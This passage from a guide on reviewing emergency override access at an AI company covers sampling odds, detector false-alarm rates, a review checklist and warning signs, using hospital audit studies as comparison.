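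The email result probably applies to curious employees anywhere, but it doesn't apply to a thief with a stolen credential, who has no job to lose and may be reading the employee's email. Hospital snoopers tend to look at one patient at a time, whereas an engineer with an emergency account could copy every customer's data in an hour. A review the next day can identify the engineer but can't recover the data, so limits on what an emergency account can reach matter more than they do in a hospital.

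Patients can help check overrides. According to Helsenorge's *How health data about you is shared*, patients in Norway can see who opened their data, when and why, usually after a week. An AI company could give its business customers a similar list of overrides that touched their data. Nobody outside the company would notice improper access to model weights, so the company has to check for that itself.

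A company with working JIT access should need its override only a few times a year, so it can review every use. This is the biggest difference from a hospital, where thousands of staff need unfamiliar patients' records every day.

### Why a sample isn't enough

Suppose a company had 200 overrides last year, two of them abusive, and a reviewer picks 20 at random. The chance that the sample contains neither abusive override is

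(180/200) × (179/199) = 0.81

so the reviewer has only a 19% chance of finding at least one.

| Overrides reviewed out of 200 | Chance of including at least one abusive override | Chance of including both |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 1% |
| 50 | 44% | 6% |
| 100 | 75% | 25% |
| 150 | 94% | 56% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises any abuse in the sample, so the real chances of catching it are lower. Reviewing the most suspicious overrides would catch more abuse than reviewing a random sample, unless the abuser knows what the reviewer looks for.

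If each review takes half an hour, reviewing all 200 overrides takes 100 hours, while a company with 12 a year needs six. A company that can't spare 100 hours should reduce the number of overrides by fixing the processes that people use them to avoid.

A language model can now reduce the work of a full review by reading every entry and listing actions that don't seem to fit the stated reason. A person still has to check the result, because the entries may contain a prompt injection.

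### Why most alarms are false

Companies also run detectors over ordinary accesses, which are far too numerous for anyone to read. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of abusive accesses and wrongly flags 5% of proper ones. In a log of 10,000 accesses, 10 are abusive. The detector then raises

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 correct alarms
- 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5 false alarms

or about 509 alarms in total. Fewer than 2% are real. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need about 85 hours to find nine abusive accesses, and would probably stop reading carefully long before that.

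The cause is the rarity of abuse. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of abuse that the detector recognises, b is the share of accesses that are abusive, and f is the share of proper accesses that it wrongly flags. To make half the alarms real in this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

Detectors can therefore perform much better in published tests than in real use. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) simulated 500 sessions in which staff of different health care providers opened shared records, 99 of them abnormal. Simple rules caught all 99, and about 85% of their alarms were correct. This implies roughly 17 false alarms among the 401 normal sessions, a rate of about 4.4%. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same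 but only 10 in 10,000 accesses were abusive, about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

Requiring two detectors to agree helps if they make different mistakes. If two detectors like the one above were independent, they would agree on about 33 alarms, of which 8 would be real. In practice, both might flag the same unusual but legitimate work, such as a night-time repair, so the improvement would be smaller.

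The company should use a detector's alarms to decide which accesses to review first. It doesn't need a detector for overrides, because it should review every one anyway.

### Reviewing one override

The reviewer should have had no part in the override and should not report to anyone who did. In a small company, the reviewer may be a holder who was off duty at the time or, for the most serious cases, an outside firm.

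Fordham University's *Emergency Access via Privileged Access Management Policy* (2023), last updated in March 2026, shows how easily the roles of approver and reviewer can overlap. The security office must confirm the emergency, approve the access and monitor it, then review it with the DevOps team within 24 hours. The deadline is good, but the office is partly reviewing its own decision. Someone outside both groups could check whether the approval was justified.

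For an AI company, the first check should happen within minutes, when the alert reaches the other holders and one of them phones the person who signed in. If that person knows nothing about it, the company should treat the credential as stolen and not wait for a review. Otherwise, the reviewer can take these steps by the end of the next working day:

1. Check that the log is complete by comparing its hashes with the copy held outside.
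2. Confirm the emergency from records that the people involved could not have created.
3. Read the stated reason and write down the actions it should have required, before looking at what they did.
4. Compare this list with the log, and ask about anything extra or missing.
5. Check that somebody has closed the account, replaced the credential and restored every relaxed rule.
6. Record a decision and what happens next.

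Writing the list first makes it harder to accept each action just because it looks normal on the page. Suppose the stated reason was "restore the order database after a failed update", and the log contains these actions:

| Time | Action | Fits the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| 04:06 | Read the database's error messages | Yes |
| 04:11 | Restored last night's backup | Yes |
| 04:24 | Exported 9,000 customers' email addresses | Unclear |
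| 04:31 | Created a key with no expiry date | No |
| 04:40 | Closed the emergency account | Yes |

The export may have been a list of customers whose orders were lost. The reviewer can check this by finding out whether the shop wrote to those customers and where the file is now. The key has no obvious purpose in a restoration, so the shop should revoke it immediately and investigate afterwards.

The consequences should depend on the reviewer's finding. If the override was proper and unavoidable, the company need only thank the holders. If an ordinary process could have handled the problem, the company should find out why nobody used it. An honest mistake calls for training or a clearer rule. Deliberate misuse calls for discipline, and the company may also have to tell the people whose data the holders opened. Staff in Norwegian health care have to check self-authorised access for abuse and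 follow up clear misuse as a data breach, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*.

Consequences probably influence people most when they expect to be caught. In a survey with 303 responses from a Taiwanese medical centre, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* found that the certainty and severity of punishment predicted whether staff intended to follow the privacy rules. The survey measured intentions, which people may overstate. The result from Jiang and colleagues, who measured behaviour, suggests that a prompt, mild response can have a large effect.

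### Signs that the override is decaying

An override can become routine over months without any single use looking wrong. Someone who isn't a holder should report a few measures every quarter:

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Number of overrides, excluding drills | A steady rise |
| Stated reasons | The same reason several times |
| Time from the end of the repair to closing the account | Hours instead of minutes |
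| Reviews finished by the deadline | Any that are late |
| Exceptions past their end date | Any |
| Reviews in which the reviewer asked a question | None for several months |

The most useful finding is often a reason that recurs across overrides, because it shows which ordinary process the company needs to build or repair. At Porto, for example, the doctors who claimed to belong in the authorised group gave the hospital grounds to check its list.

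If a quarter passes with no overrides, engineers may be using permanent keys instead, so the company should search for these keys before concluding that nothing went wrong. It can also test the reviewers by adding an unexplained but harmless action to a drill and seeing whether anyone asks about it.

### Fear of review

Some people object that reviewing every override makes staff hesitate in a real emergency. An engineer who expects harsh questioning may spend twenty minutes looking for an approver while an attacker copies customer data, and in a hospital, hesitation could kill a patient.

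The Porto figures give this objection some support. Doctors turned back 177 times, and Farinha and colleagues didn't examine whether any of those doctors had needed the report for a patient. A warning that deters people who are only curious can also deter a cautious doctor who has a good reason to open the report.

Dropping the review would be a poor remedy, because an override without effective review can quickly become ordinary access, as it did in the Norwegian hospitals. The company can instead reduce the fear by judging whether the engineer's decision was reasonable given what she knew at the time. If she saw signs of a theft and opened the override, she acted properly even if the cause turned out to be a faulty sensor. The company should put this rule in writing, and managers have to follow it the first time somebody raises a costly false alarm.

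Written triggers help because the engineer can point to the one she followed. Drills also help because people who have been through several reviews know that most are short and dull. The company should also review serious incidents in which nobody used the override, and ask whether anyone considered using it but held back. If an engineer waited because she feared the review, the company should treat that as a fault in the procedure and correct it.
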